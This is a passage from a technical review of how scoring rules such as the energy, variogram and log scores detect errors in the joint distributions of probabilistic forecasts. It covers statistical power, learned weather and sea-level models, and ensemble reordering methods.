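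This percentage was small for wrong correlations. Treating two perfectly correlated quantities as independent is the worst case, and it raises the score by 7.4%. With a true correlation of 0.8, none of the forecasts Pinson and Tastu tried raised the score by as much as 4%, and predicting 0.4 raised it by less than 2%. The worst case for Gaussians grows with the number of quantities but stays below 15%. Errors in the mean raised the score far more, partly because they tried mean errors of up to 15 standard deviations. Pinson and Tastu conjectured that the energy score could hardly distinguish forecasts that differ only in the dependence between quantities.

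Scheuerer and Hamill responded in 2015 with the variogram score. Their simulations, as Alexander and colleagues describe them, had 5 or 15 quantities with Gaussian or Poisson distributions. The energy score was again only weakly sensitive to wrong correlations. Of the scores compared, only the variogram score of order 0.5 ranked the true forecast first without difficulty. A case study with wind speed forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado also favored the variogram scores.

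### Why percentages mislead

Ziel and Berk rejected relative change as a measure in 2019. Adding 1,000 to every score, for example, would shrink all the percentage changes to nearly zero without affecting which forecast scores better or how reliably it does so.

They compared the average score difference with its noise instead, using the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists designed for comparing point forecasts. For each test case, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's to get a difference Δ. Over n independent cases, the test statistic is

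DM = mean of Δ / (standard deviation of Δ / √n).

If the models are equally good, DM is usually between −2 and 2. Suppose one model's score is 2% worse on average over 100 cases. If the difference has a standard deviation of 4% from case to case, DM is 5, which is strong evidence that the model is worse. If the standard deviation is 40%, DM is 0.5, which is well within the usual range for equally good models.

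Ziel and Berk repeated the two-variable experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 samples per forecast.

| Score | Relative change if the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast is 0.3 | Forecast correlations that give a DM of about 4 or more if the true one is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5% | −0.5 or below, 0.4 or above |
| Variogram, order 1 | 25% | −0.5 or below, 0.6 or above |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 175% | −0.4 or below, 0.4 or above |

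The percentages differ by a factor of 35, but errors of similar size give the same level of evidence with each score. The energy score did slightly better here than the variogram score, and almost as well as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits Gaussian data best.

Ziel and Berk then compared different kinds of error, sizing each so that it worsened the log score by 0.35 nats. With 256 outcomes, the average DM was about 3 to 8 for the energy score and 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. It was 3 to 9 for the variogram score, except for errors in the mean, which that score did not detect.

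Their last simulation favors the energy score most clearly. A person takes one shower every morning, at six, seven or eight o'clock, and electricity use peaks in that hour. A wrong forecast gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak. Its marginals are right, but it predicts no shower on 30% of mornings and three showers on 4%. With only 32 outcomes, the energy score identified this forecast and six others as wrong. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each missed at least one of the seven, because neither is strictly proper.

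These results come from problems with two or three quantities and thousands of samples per forecast, mostly with hundreds of outcomes. DM grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, so an average DM of 3 with 256 outcomes corresponds to an average of about 1 with 30 outcomes. An evaluator with 30 outcomes would detect the error only about a quarter of the time.

The test also needs independent cases, or a correction for dependence. In an example with airline passenger numbers, Ziel and Berk report DM values of up to 158 for the copula energy score from 19 forecasts. Each forecast covers 12 months and starts four months after the one before, so neighboring forecasts share eight months of data. The wrong models were very wrong, but 158 surely overstates the evidence. An evaluator who cuts one long robot recording into overlapping rollouts would have the same problem.

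### Eight models of financial markets

Alexander and colleagues tested the scores with more realistic models. They fitted eight forecasting models to daily exchange rates, US interest rates and commodity prices, with eight variables in each dataset. On each of 198 dates, each model in turn was treated as the true distribution and used to generate 5,000 outcomes. A good score should rank that model above the other seven.

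They also counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. When the true model's correlations changed over time, the average rates were as follows.

| Score | How often a wrong model won |
|---|---|
| Variogram, order 0.5 | 31–32% |
| Variogram, order 1, and energy | 39–42% |
| Variogram, order 2 | 50–54% |

The variogram score of order 0.5 was the most reliable overall. In an example with exchange rates, the true model ranked first almost every time when scores were averaged over 5,000 outcomes, except under the variogram score of order 2. With 100 outcomes, each of three wrong models sometimes got a better energy score than the true one.

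These results support Ziel and Berk's argument about percentages but not their preference for the energy score. The variogram score of order 2 had by far the largest relative differences, with wrong models scoring on average 78 times as high as the true one, compared with 1.23 times for the energy score. Yet the order-2 variogram score made the most mistakes. It squares the gaps and then squares the errors in them, so a few extreme outcomes dominate the average.

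The study is more informative about general model errors than about wrong correlations. Its models differ in their marginals and in how much history they use, and all but one assume a fixed dependence structure. Two of them differ only in whether correlations change over time, and the scores were least reliable at distinguishing that pair. With 100 outcomes, even the variogram score of order 0.5 sometimes gave the wrong model the better score.

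### How often would a test catch the error?

*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi et al., 2023) measures statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real error. Power depends on the number of quantities d, the number of observed outcomes n and the number of samples m in each forecast.

Each trial draws one outcome, m samples from the true distribution and m samples from a forecast with a known error. The difference between the two scores is Δ. After 1,000 trials, Marcotte and colleagues calculate its mean μ and standard deviation σ. If they allow a false alarm rate of 5%, then

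power = Φ(√n × μ/σ − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The quantity √n × μ/σ is roughly the DM value an evaluator would get on average.

They planted 19 errors. Eleven affect the marginals, six add or remove correlations, and two change the number of peaks in the distribution. For every d from 16 to 4,096, they adjusted the size of each error until the log score detected it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes. This shows how well the other scores can replace the log score when a model supplies no density.

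The table shows the results with 30 outcomes for a forecast that treats the quantities as independent when every pair is positively correlated.

| Score | Power |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 5%, the same as the false alarm rate |
| Energy | 50% with 16 quantities and at least 8,192 samples; 20% with up to 64 quantities and at least 512 samples |
| Variogram | at least 20% with up to 128 quantities, for any number of samples |
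| Dawid–Sebastiani | 80%, but only with 32 quantities and 16,384 samples |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score has an advantage because the simulated data are Gaussian. Even so, it needs 512 samples per quantity to match the log score.

Low power at 30 outcomes translates directly into a need for more data. The formula gives the number of outcomes that would raise each power to 80%:

| Power with 30 outcomes | Outcomes needed for 80% |
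|---|---|
| 50% | 70 |
| 20% | 290 |
| 10% | 1,400 |
| 7% | 6,500 |
| 5% | no number is enough |

Marcotte and colleagues conclude that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to detect missing correlations as well as the log score does, a requirement they call highly impractical.

Errors in the shape of the distribution were even harder to detect. When the forecast had two peaks and the truth had one, with the same means and covariances, only the energy score had noticeable power, and it too would have needed hundreds of outcomes. The energy score did no better than chance at detecting missing skew. It and the CRPS were much better at detecting a wrong mean, provided there were more samples than quantities. The variogram score often did well on errors that the other two detected poorly, so combining it with one of them detects more kinds of error.

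Marcotte and colleagues set the size of the errors so that the log score can barely detect them. The log score combines evidence from every pair of quantities, so this size shrinks as the number of quantities, d, grows. The missing correlation between each pair is 0.21 with 16 quantities and 0.0012 with 4,096. Low power in high dimensions therefore partly reflects smaller errors.

Small errors in correlation can still matter. By the formula for the variance of a total, a correlation of 0.0012 between all pairs of 4,096 quantities makes the variance of their sum almost six times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. If the quantities are correlated only in separate pairs, a barely detectable correlation at that size is 0.02, which raises the variance of the sum by just 2%. A planner that relies on totals would be badly wrong in the first case but could ignore the error in the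 second.

Forecasting researchers usually work with far less data than these scores require. Marcotte and colleagues found that recent papers compared models on between 5 and 57 test periods, with 240 to 60,000 quantities and 100 to 1,000 samples per forecast. A popular electricity dataset contains 5,790 time points, but researchers usually test on seven periods. Using more of the available data would increase statistical power, and so would drawing more samples, up to a limit.

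### The solar power test

Marcotte and colleagues also tested the scores on a practical decision. The manager of a network of solar plants chooses which 50 plants to keep running and how much electricity to promise in each ten-minute period. Each promised unit earns 1, and each promised unit that isn't delivered costs 10. A manager who thinks the plants vary independently may choose plants that are all under the same clouds.

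The true distribution of a real network is unknown, so the experiment used the predictions of a forecasting model trained on solar data as the truth. The forecasts covered 12 hours, with d = 9,864 quantities, n = 30 outcomes and m = 100 samples. The experiment then introduced three errors and measured how much each one reduced profit.

| Error | Profit lost | Power of CRPS | Power of energy score | Power of variogram score |
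|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The appendix gives lower figures for some entries: 0.37, 0.30 and 0.30 in the second row, and 0.10 for the energy score in the third row. The log score detected all three errors with near certainty.

Here the energy score always detected the missing correlations but usually missed an error in the mean that was more than twice as harmful. The usual complaint is the opposite, that the score detects errors in the mean better than errors in correlations. It also detected the missing correlations far more reliably than the simulations would suggest for a problem with almost 100 times as many quantities as samples.

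One reason is that the error was enormous. The probability of missing it was about 10⁻⁷⁷²⁸, whereas Marcotte and colleagues set each error in their simulations so that the log score would miss it one time in five. Clouds can also affect many plants for many periods in a row, and the energy score is much more sensitive to such widespread correlations than to local ones. In Marcotte and colleagues' simulations with 16 quantities, the energy score's power rises to 100% as the correlation shared by all quantities gets stronger.

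The test also left out much of the usual sampling noise. Drawing fresh samples for every outcome would have taken too much computation, so Marcotte and colleagues reused one set of 100. Each sample in turn served as the outcome, with the other 99 as the forecast. They acknowledge that this makes the power estimates too high. They also removed the correlations by shuffling the same values among the samples, so the two forecasts had nearly identical marginals and much of the remaining noise canceled out. An evaluator comparing two separately trained world models would not have this advantage.

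Two further datasets gave weaker results. The energy score had a power of 0.34 and the variogram score 0.30 when the correlations were removed from air pollution forecasts. For electricity use, the figures were 0.35 and 0.71. The log score nearly always detected both errors, so the sample-based scores can miss large correlation errors in realistic data too.

### Recent practice

Researchers still disagree about how well the energy score detects wrong correlations. A 2025 review by Waghmare and Ziegel repeats Pinson and Tastu's claim that it distinguishes poorly between correlation structures. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) calls the question open and adds a variogram score that compares only nearby weather stations.

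Many evaluators now combine the tools from both sides of the argument. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026), for example, evaluates weather forecasts with both the energy and variogram scores and applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the differences. Combining tools doesn't guarantee a clear answer. *WIRED* (2026), a method for forecasting several time series together, models how the dependence between them changes. On simulated data, replacing that model with a fixed dependence structure raised the energy score by 0.00002 ± 0.00003 and the variogram score by 0.00006 ± 0.00004. Neither result is convincing evidence that the more complex model is better.

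*A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) proposes testing a car-following model by fitting it twice, once by minimizing the energy score and once by minimizing the variogram score. Such a model predicts the gap between a driver and the car ahead. Errors in speed add up in the gap, so errors in the gap are strongly correlated over time. If the two fits disagree, the model's assumptions about noise are probably wrong, for instance because it treats random changes in acceleration as independent from moment to moment. With limited data, the fits will also differ somewhat by chance, so the evaluator has to know how much disagreement to expect from a correct model.

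Waghmare and Ziegel explain that a test can also lose power because the CRPS, which has the same units as the forecast quantity, gives more weight to cases with a wide spread of outcomes. In a robot's test set, a few fast, unpredictable scenes could therefore hide a consistent difference in the many slow ones. Bolin and Wallin proposed a scaled version of the CRPS in 2023 to correct this.

### Noise and bias from small ensembles

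An evaluator can often generate more rollouts but not more real outcomes, and extra rollouts can partly make up for having few outcomes. In the earlier example with 100 quantities, missing a correlation of 0.3 between neighbors raised the energy score by 0.0016, while sampling noise with 100 rollouts was about 0.07 for each model. If the two models' rollouts are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Detecting the error 80% of the time would then take about 24,000 outcomes with 100 rollouts per case, about 2,400 with 1,000 rollouts, and about 240 with 10,000. More rollouts stop helping much once the sampling noise is smaller than the variation between outcomes, which extra rollouts cannot reduce.

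Ziel and Berk also found that large ensembles can be necessary, even with three quantities. In the shower example, the energy score's DM values with 16 samples were far below their maximum for most of the errors. For three errors, they did not level off until about 1,024 samples, and for the two hardest, even 16,384 may not have been enough. The variogram score performed about as well with 16 or 32 samples as with thousands, probably because it needs only one average for each pair of quantities.

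Large ensembles can take a lot of computation to produce and score. Pinson and Tastu used only ten samples for each wind power forecast of 645 quantities, and scoring a year of hourly forecasts still took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores.

Small ensembles also bias the standard energy score because, like the standard CRPS, it counts each sample's zero distance to itself. With m independent samples, this raises a perfect forecast's expected score by a factor of 1 + 1/m. A perfect forecast with 10 samples therefore scores 10% worse than one with unlimited samples, which is more than the 7.4% penalty for ignoring a perfect correlation between two quantities. If one world model is scored on 10 rollouts and another on 100, the standard score could easily rank the worse model higher.

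Giving every model the same number of rollouts only partly solves the problem. For independent Gaussian quantities, a ten-sample forecast gets its best expected standard score when its spread is about 17% too narrow. A developer who tunes a model on this score would make it overconfident.

On average, the fair version equals the score the model would get with unlimited samples. Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, trace the idea to work by Fricker and colleagues in 2013, which Ferro extended a year later. The fair version requires the samples to be exchangeable, meaning no sample has a special role. Random rollouts from one model satisfy this, but the six futures in Branch-JEPA do not, because each has its own weight and together they are the model's entire prediction.

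Fair scores remove the bias but not the noise. Marcotte and colleagues used fair estimates of the energy score, so bias cannot explain the score's low power with few samples.

The bias can be much larger for the log score, which evaluators sometimes estimate by fitting a Gaussian to the samples. Leutbecher, Baran and Ben Bouallègue give a fair version in *Evaluating multivariate ensemble forecasts* and test it on weather forecasts with up to 100 members. For temperatures at nine neighboring points, their formula implies that the uncorrected score of a perfect Gaussian forecast is about 8 nats too high with 16 members and about 0.3 nats too high with 100. The fair version works only if there are at least three more samples than quantities, which is slightly stricter than the requirement for the Dawid–Sebastiani score.

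## Do learned weather models get the joint distribution right?

Learned weather models are the best-tested world models. Like a robot's world model, they produce rollouts, and forecasters can compare each rollout with a detailed record of what happened. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), the test year had about 1,460 starting times, four a day, and the model predicted 87 million values at each step.

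Weather models, however, learn p(s′ | s) rather than p(s′ | s, a). They have no action input because forecast users cannot change the weather. Testing them can show whether a learned model correctly predicts which outcomes occur together, but not whether it predicts how those outcomes would differ under another plan. The atmosphere also has no agents that react to each other, as two drivers do.

### A joint forecast from a marginal loss

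Alet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, introduced FGN (functional generative networks). It predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from the two latest states, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days. During training, the model generates two samples of the next state. The loss averages the CRPS over every variable, location and height, so no term compares different locations. Lang and colleagues list several other global models trained with CRPS-based losses, including AIFS-CRPS, FourCastNet 3 and Huracan.

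Such a loss does not determine the joint distribution. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for each location could minimize it without capturing any spatial correlation. The joint distribution depends on how FGN generates its randomness. At each step, FGN draws one vector of 32 random numbers, the only source of randomness in its 87 million outputs, and uses it to adjust the network's internal layers in the same way everywhere on the globe.

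Suppose tomorrow's temperature is uncertain by 1 °C in each of two neighboring towns. A model with separate noise for each town could get the best possible CRPS with independent errors. A model with a single shared random number z can't make the errors independent in any simple way. It could still make one town warmer by z and the other colder by z, which would give the right marginals but a correlation with the wrong sign. But FGN uses the same weights at every location, and neighboring towns have similar weather, so the network would have to learn to distinguish the towns to make them respond to z in opposite ways, and this wouldn't lower the loss.

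By this argument, a realistic joint distribution is likely but not guaranteed. Alet and colleagues speculate, in their version of the argument, that under such tight constraints the easiest way to get all the marginals right is to model how the variables depend on each other.

FGN also has four separately trained networks to represent epistemic uncertainty. Each forecast trajectory keeps the same network throughout, like the TS∞ rule in PETS, but draws a new noise vector at every step.

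The last stage of the model's training does indirectly penalize some errors in the joint distribution. Its autoregressive loss averages the CRPS over up to eight steps. Tomorrow's wind at one place depends on today's pressure at many places, so a wrong combination of pressures at the first step can worsen the marginals at later steps. To check how much this matters, Alet and colleagues also trained a version on single steps only.

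### FGN against GenCast

The main comparison was with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model that had outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model trained to generate the whole next state jointly, so it should have been better at capturing dependence across that state.

Alet and colleagues tested dependence by scoring quantities that combine several predictions. In one test, they averaged each variable over regions 120 to 3,828 kilometers wide and computed the CRPS of the averages. As with the robot's total trip time, the spread of an average depends on how its parts are correlated, so a forecast with the wrong dependence predicts the wrong spread for the regional average.

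| Quantity scored with CRPS | FGN's average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single variables at single points | 6.5% |
| Regional averages | 8.7% |
| Regional maxima | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, from its east–west and north–south parts | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two heights | 7.8% |

FGN did better than GenCast in 99.9% of the comparisons of regional averages and 99% of those of regional maxima. The version trained only on single steps, with one network of GenCast's size and the same 12-hour steps, still did better on 91% of the single-point comparisons and on most of the joint ones. FGN's joint structure therefore does not come from multi-step training, although that training improved the forecasts and removed a rare instability that had ruined roughly one in a thousand 15-day forecasts.

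These scores don't isolate dependence, because more accurate marginals also improve forecasts of regional averages. FGN was 6.5% better at single points, so much of its 8.7% advantage on averages may come from better marginals. The results show that FGN's joint forecasts are more useful than GenCast's, but they don't measure how close either model comes to the true joint distribution.

Alet and colleagues also compared power spectra, which measure how much a field varies at each spatial scale. FGN's spectra mostly matched those of the real atmosphere, without the loss of fine detail that makes some learned forecasts blurry. But a spectrum doesn't show whether features are in the right places relative to one another. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) therefore builds surrogate ensembles whose perturbations have the same spectra as those of a real ensemble.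 If the real ensemble scores no better than its surrogate, its score comes from the spectrum alone.

Tropical cyclones are a more practical test, since a forecast storm will only persist if the model keeps wind and pressure consistent for days. Between three and five and a half days ahead, FGN's average track was about as accurate as GenCast's with one day less lead time. Part of the gain came from FGN's shorter time steps, which make storms easier to follow, but a version with 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast from two days ahead onward. FGN's probabilities that a storm would pass through a given place were also more useful than GenCast's for deciding whether to prepare.

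Independent evaluations support the track results. The US National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2025* reports that the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts at short range. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model ranked first for track forecasts in the 2026 season as of September, based on verification data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Both evaluations cover later FGN models, which learn directly from cyclone records. They also score only the storm's position, and an accurate average position is weak evidence that the ensemble members have the right joint distribution.

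### Where the marginal loss leaves room for error

FGN's forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh the network computes on. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may constrain the output slightly too much and create false correlations between nearby points.

The problem is clearer in FGN's successor, which has a similar loss. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, write that a marginal CRPS lets the model "cheat" on the covariance to improve its scores at single points. They found no systematic loss of skill for rainfall over larger areas, but individual ensemble members had visible faults:

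- Hexagonal patterns appear in most variables, most strongly in rainfall and in forecasts for weather stations.
- Station temperatures jump at every six-hour boundary, when the model draws a new noise vector.
- In the station forecasts, a member tends to be too warm or too cold over the whole globe at once, by an amount that changes with each new vector.

We would expect the last fault if the network used the shared noise as a convenient source of spread. Each station gets the right amount of uncertainty, but part of it is shared by all stations. Suppose 1,000 stations have independent errors of 1 °C, and a model attributes a tenth of the variance to a worldwide offset. Its forecast distribution for any one station is still correct, but its uncertainty for the average over all stations is 0.32 °C instead of 0.03 °C.

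Rasp and colleagues note that the quantiles at each location are largely free of these faults outside Antarctica, so the forecasts remain useful for estimating the chance of frost at one place and time. But estimating the chance that frost lasts from one six-hour block into the next relies on the faulty part of the forecast.

WeatherNext 3 also represents epistemic uncertainty differently, using two networks instead of four and adding dropout that is redrawn for each member at every time step. Because of the redrawing, errors that would otherwise persist can partly cancel over a long rollout, as with redrawn ensemble members in PETS. Rasp and colleagues introduced the change to preserve the ensemble's spread and didn't test its effect on dependence between steps.

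Another option is to change the loss. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) trains AIFS-CRPS with the CRPS at two spatial scales, weighted equally. Errors in how neighboring points combine then affect the loss at the larger scale.

### A sea-level model with the opposite result

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found that a learned model did well at single locations but badly on joint structure. Their diffusion model forecasts weekly sea level 2 to 12 weeks ahead at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida, and outputs all eight values together. They trained it on data from 1993–2018 and tested it on 184 starting dates from 2022 to 2025, with 500 samples per forecast.

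The reference was climatology, here random draws of past sea levels from the same week of the year. A skill score of 0 means the model is as good as climatology, and 1 means it is perfect. The model's CRPS skill was positive at every lead time. Its energy skill was positive at short lead times and slightly, but not significantly, negative at 8 and 12 weeks. Its variogram skill was negative at every lead time.

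Howard and Barnes used a shuffle test to find out how much of each score came from dependence. They randomly reordered the samples at each station separately, which leaves every marginal unchanged but destroys the correlations between stations. For example, suppose three samples give the sea level in centimeters at two neighboring stations, and the real levels are 5 and 6.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average gap |
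|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 and −9 | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 | 1 |
| Shuffled | −10 and 11 | 0 and −9 | 10 and 1 | 13 |

The CRPS is the same in both rows, but because the real gap is 1, a variogram score of order 1 is zero for the original forecast and large for the shuffled one.

Shuffling the sea-level forecasts barely changed the energy score, which responds only weakly to correlations, but it made the variogram score much worse. The diffusion model had therefore learned real dependence. It lost more variogram skill from shuffling than climatology did. Howard and Barnes conclude that the model's joint structure differs from climatology's but is still worse.

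The marginals also seem to explain at least part of the model's deficit in variogram skill relative to climatology. The model starts with less skill and loses more when shuffling removes the correlations, so it must still be behind when the two forecasts differ only in their marginals. However, the variogram score doesn't split neatly into a marginal part and a dependence part.

A model can have better marginals by the CRPS but a worse variogram score because the two scores weigh the same error very differently when stations are strongly correlated. Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, which have a correlation of 0.98, had by far the largest variogram deficit of any pair. If the uncertainty at each station is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 2 centimeters. If a forecast is then 1 centimeter too high at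 one station and 1 centimeter too low at the other, but otherwise perfect, the expected CRPS at each rises by 0.5%. The variogram score of order 0.5, which Howard and Barnes used, rises by 27% for that pair, even though the predicted correlation is exactly right.

Howard and Barnes attribute the deficit at these two stations to the model correlating them too strongly. Small, opposite biases would also produce the deficit.

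The choice of reference could also widen the difference between the two skills. Howard and Barnes describe removing the seasonal cycle from the data, but not the long-term rise in sea level. If the rise is still present, draws from 1993–2018 are too low for 2022–2025 at every station, which makes climatology easy to beat on the CRPS. An offset shared by all stations cancels in the variogram score, so it would not worsen climatology's score there.

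### Does more data close the gap?

The sea-level model had only 26 years of data to learn from. To test whether that was the problem, Howard and Barnes turned to Lorenz-96, a simple chaotic system that can supply unlimited data. It has 40 variables arranged in a ring, and each changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F,

with F = 8. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather. They trained diffusion models on eight amounts of data, equivalent to between 0.7 and 170 years.

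For forecasts five days ahead, CRPS skill and variogram skill both improved with more data, but variogram skill was always lower. At ten days, CRPS skill kept improving with more data while variogram skill stayed near zero, and at 15 days both were near zero. A linear regression with Gaussian errors and a full covariance matrix showed the same pattern. Howard and Barnes conclude that the problem is structural and that more data may not fix it.

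They then compared five-day forecasts from different types of ensemble, using the ratio of variogram skill to CRPS skill. A ratio of 1 would mean no gap between the two.

| Ensemble | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True equations, tiny changes to the starting state | 1.02 |
| True equations, larger changes to match the diffusion model's spread | 0.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Learned deterministic model, with the same two sizes of change | 0.42–0.58 |

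Howard and Barnes take this as evidence that the failure belongs to learned models and not to ensemble forecasting in general.

The difficulty is that even a perfect forecast doesn't have a constant ratio. The variogram score concerns the size of the gap between two values, regardless of which is larger. A forecast that narrows down each value only a little says almost nothing about the size of the gap. For two independent Gaussian quantities with equal variance, a forecast that makes perfect use of limited information has the following skills, with a variogram score of order 0.5:

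| CRPS skill | Variogram skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 19% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.25 |

Every forecast in this table has the correct joint distribution given the information it uses. A correct but weak forecast would therefore have positive CRPS skill and almost no variogram skill, as in the ten-day results. This would also explain why the linear regression showed the same pattern. Comparing 0.91 with 0.75 is informative only if the two ensembles have similar CRPS skill, and matching their spread doesn't ensure that. Lorenz-96 is not Gaussian, so the table can't establish that the diffusion model's dependence was right. It can't explain the sea-level result either, because a correct forecast never has negative skill.

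The ensemble based on the true equations also had an advantage no real weather model has, because those equations generated the test data. In Lorenz-96, the exact starting state determines the whole future, so the correct forecast is a single trajectory. All the spread in the diffusion model's forecast therefore reflects what it failed to learn. Real forecasts also need spread because forecasters don't know the starting state exactly.

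Network size may matter too. The sea-level model is a plain network with three hidden layers, and the Lorenz-96 model has 32 channels regardless of the amount of training data. By comparison, each of FGN's four networks has about 180 million parameters. If a network is too small to represent the right distribution, more data won't help, but a larger network might.

FGN's results suggest the opposite, but they don't directly refute Howard and Barnes. Alet and colleagues reported neither variogram scores nor a shuffle test, and they compared FGN with GenCast instead of climatology.

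Data assimilation offers more direct evidence about covariances. In this step, forecasters correct a short forecast with new observations. If a thermometer reads 2 °C above the forecast, the ensemble's covariances determine how much to adjust the temperature nearby and the wind above it. Wrong covariances spread the correction to the wrong places, and those errors carry into the next forecast. Howard and Barnes cite a 2025 study by Slivinski and colleagues in which learned models exaggerated the covariances until the forecasts became unstable.

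*Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) found no such breakdown in its learned model, which kept a realistic covariance structure over many cycles of forecasting and correction, with lower errors than the physics-based version. The paper compares the two versions' covariances only qualitatively, using a small ensemble at the end of the test period, and they differed in magnitude and detail. Still, it shows that a model learned from data can produce usable covariances.

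This evidence supports a narrower claim than Howard and Barnes make. A learned model can have good CRPS skill and poor variogram skill, so evaluators need to check both. The experiments do not establish that learned models in general get dependence wrong, or that more data would not help.

### When the output format limits the correlation

Some errors in dependence have a simpler cause than learning. The Korean station forecasts by Yi and Seo, from the earlier comparison of the log and energy scores, are an example. Their network outputs a triangular matrix L, and the predicted covariance is LLᵀ. To keep the calculation stable, they require each diagonal entry of L to be at least 0.05.

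This bound limits how strongly two variables can be correlated. For two quantities with variance 1 and correlation r, the second diagonal entry is √(1 − r²), which is the uncertainty left in the second quantity once the first is known. With a minimum of 0.05, r can't exceed 0.99875. The two pressure measures at a station, one at the station's own height and one converted to sea level, are correlated more strongly than that. One hour ahead, the model's predicted variance for the difference between them was 10.5 times the actual mean squared error.

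Yi and Seo solved the problem by having the network predict the difference between the pressures instead of the sea-level pressure. The bound stayed at 0.05 but now applied to a quantity with a much smaller scale. The CRPS of the pressure difference fell by 40% to 67%, while the average energy score improved by only 0.26%. Before the change, the learned correlations gave worse forecasts than a fixed correlation matrix, but afterward they gave better ones at every lead time.

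They then tested what the correlations had captured. As in a shuffle test, they kept the marginals and replaced only the correlations, but they used replacements that were harder to beat than independence. Using a fixed matrix estimated from the training data worsened the CRPS of the pressure difference by 11% to 25%. Swapping the learned matrices among stations at the same moment worsened it by 7.2% to 15.0%. The learned correlations therefore contain station-specific information that an average matrix or another station's matrix lacks.

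The second test is limited because each matrix describes five variables at one station, so exchanging matrices doesn't test how the weather at different stations is related. The conversion to sea level also depends on a station's altitude, so a matrix from a mountain station would fit a coastal station badly in any weather. Some of the 7.2% to 15.0% probably reflects these permanent differences rather than the day's conditions.

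### Restoring dependence by reordering

Weather services damage joint distributions when they correct ensemble forecasts, and have long had to repair them. An ensemble may be too warm at one station and have too little spread at another, so forecasters fit a corrected distribution for each variable and station. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (Buchner, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate corrections lose the relationships that the original ensemble contained.

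The most popular remedy is ensemble copula coupling. It draws one value per ensemble member from each corrected distribution, then arranges the values in the same rank order as the original forecasts. Suppose a three-member ensemble predicts wind speeds at two stations, and the corrected values are 5, 7 and 10 meters per second at the first and 4, 6 and 8 at the second.

| Member | Original forecast | After correction and reordering |
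|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 5 | 5 and 4 |
| B | 6 and 9 | 7 and 8 |
| C | 8 and 7 | 10 and 6 |

Member B had the middle value at the first station and the highest at the second, so it gets the middle corrected value at the first and the highest corrected value at the second. The marginals come from the correction, and the dependence between stations comes from the ensemble. Sklar's theorem allows the two to be combined this way.

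This works only if the original ensemble has the right dependence. The Schaake shuffle instead takes the rank order from observations on past dates. Some versions choose dates when the forecast was similar to the current one, or when the observed weather fits the current marginals.

Past observations show how strongly stations vary together overall, but the dependence that matters for a forecast is among the errors that remain once the forecast is known. Two towns' temperatures may be strongly correlated because both towns are warm in the same weather, but if the forecast already predicts that weather, the remaining errors may be nearly independent.

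*Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* presents an algorithm that searches directly for a good rank order. It starts from past observations, then repeatedly picks a station and two ensemble members at random and swaps their ranks. It keeps a swap only if it improves a combination of the energy and variogram scores on past forecasts. After 50,000 attempts, it applies the resulting order to new forecasts. For wind speeds at 129 German stations, the method improved the energy score by 1.1% to 1.7% and the variogram score by 5.5% to 8.0% over the best version of the Schaake shuffle.

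In a check in the study's appendix, one optimized order improved the variogram score by 7.8% over the best Schaake shuffle, which takes its order from past observations, and by 7.6% over a random order. The best Schaake shuffle was therefore only about as strong a baseline as a random order here, which fits the idea that observations and forecast errors can have quite different dependence.

The same numbers cast doubt on the study's reference for independence, whose variogram score was 27% worse than that of the Schaake shuffle. An independent forecast should score about as well as a random order. The reference uses evenly spaced quantiles from each corrected distribution, probably in sorted order. If so, the stations are perfectly dependent, because they all reach their highest values in the same member.

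Reordering also works outside weather. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) applies it to general-purpose time-series forecasting models without retraining them. With 100 samples, the average CRPS changed by less than 0.02%, while the joint scores that reordering targeted improved substantially.

The technique could also help settle the question about the sea-level model. If Howard and Barnes kept the diffusion model's values at each station but arranged them in the rank order of past observations, the rearranged forecast would have the same marginals as the original. Any difference between their variogram scores would then come from dependence alone.

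## What have tests on robots and traffic found, and do they hold for the agent's own plans?

Robots and cars plan with models that, unlike weather models, take actions as input. Researchers have tested the uncertainty of these models on much less data than they have for weather models, and mostly for one quantity at a time.

### A walking robot's ensemble

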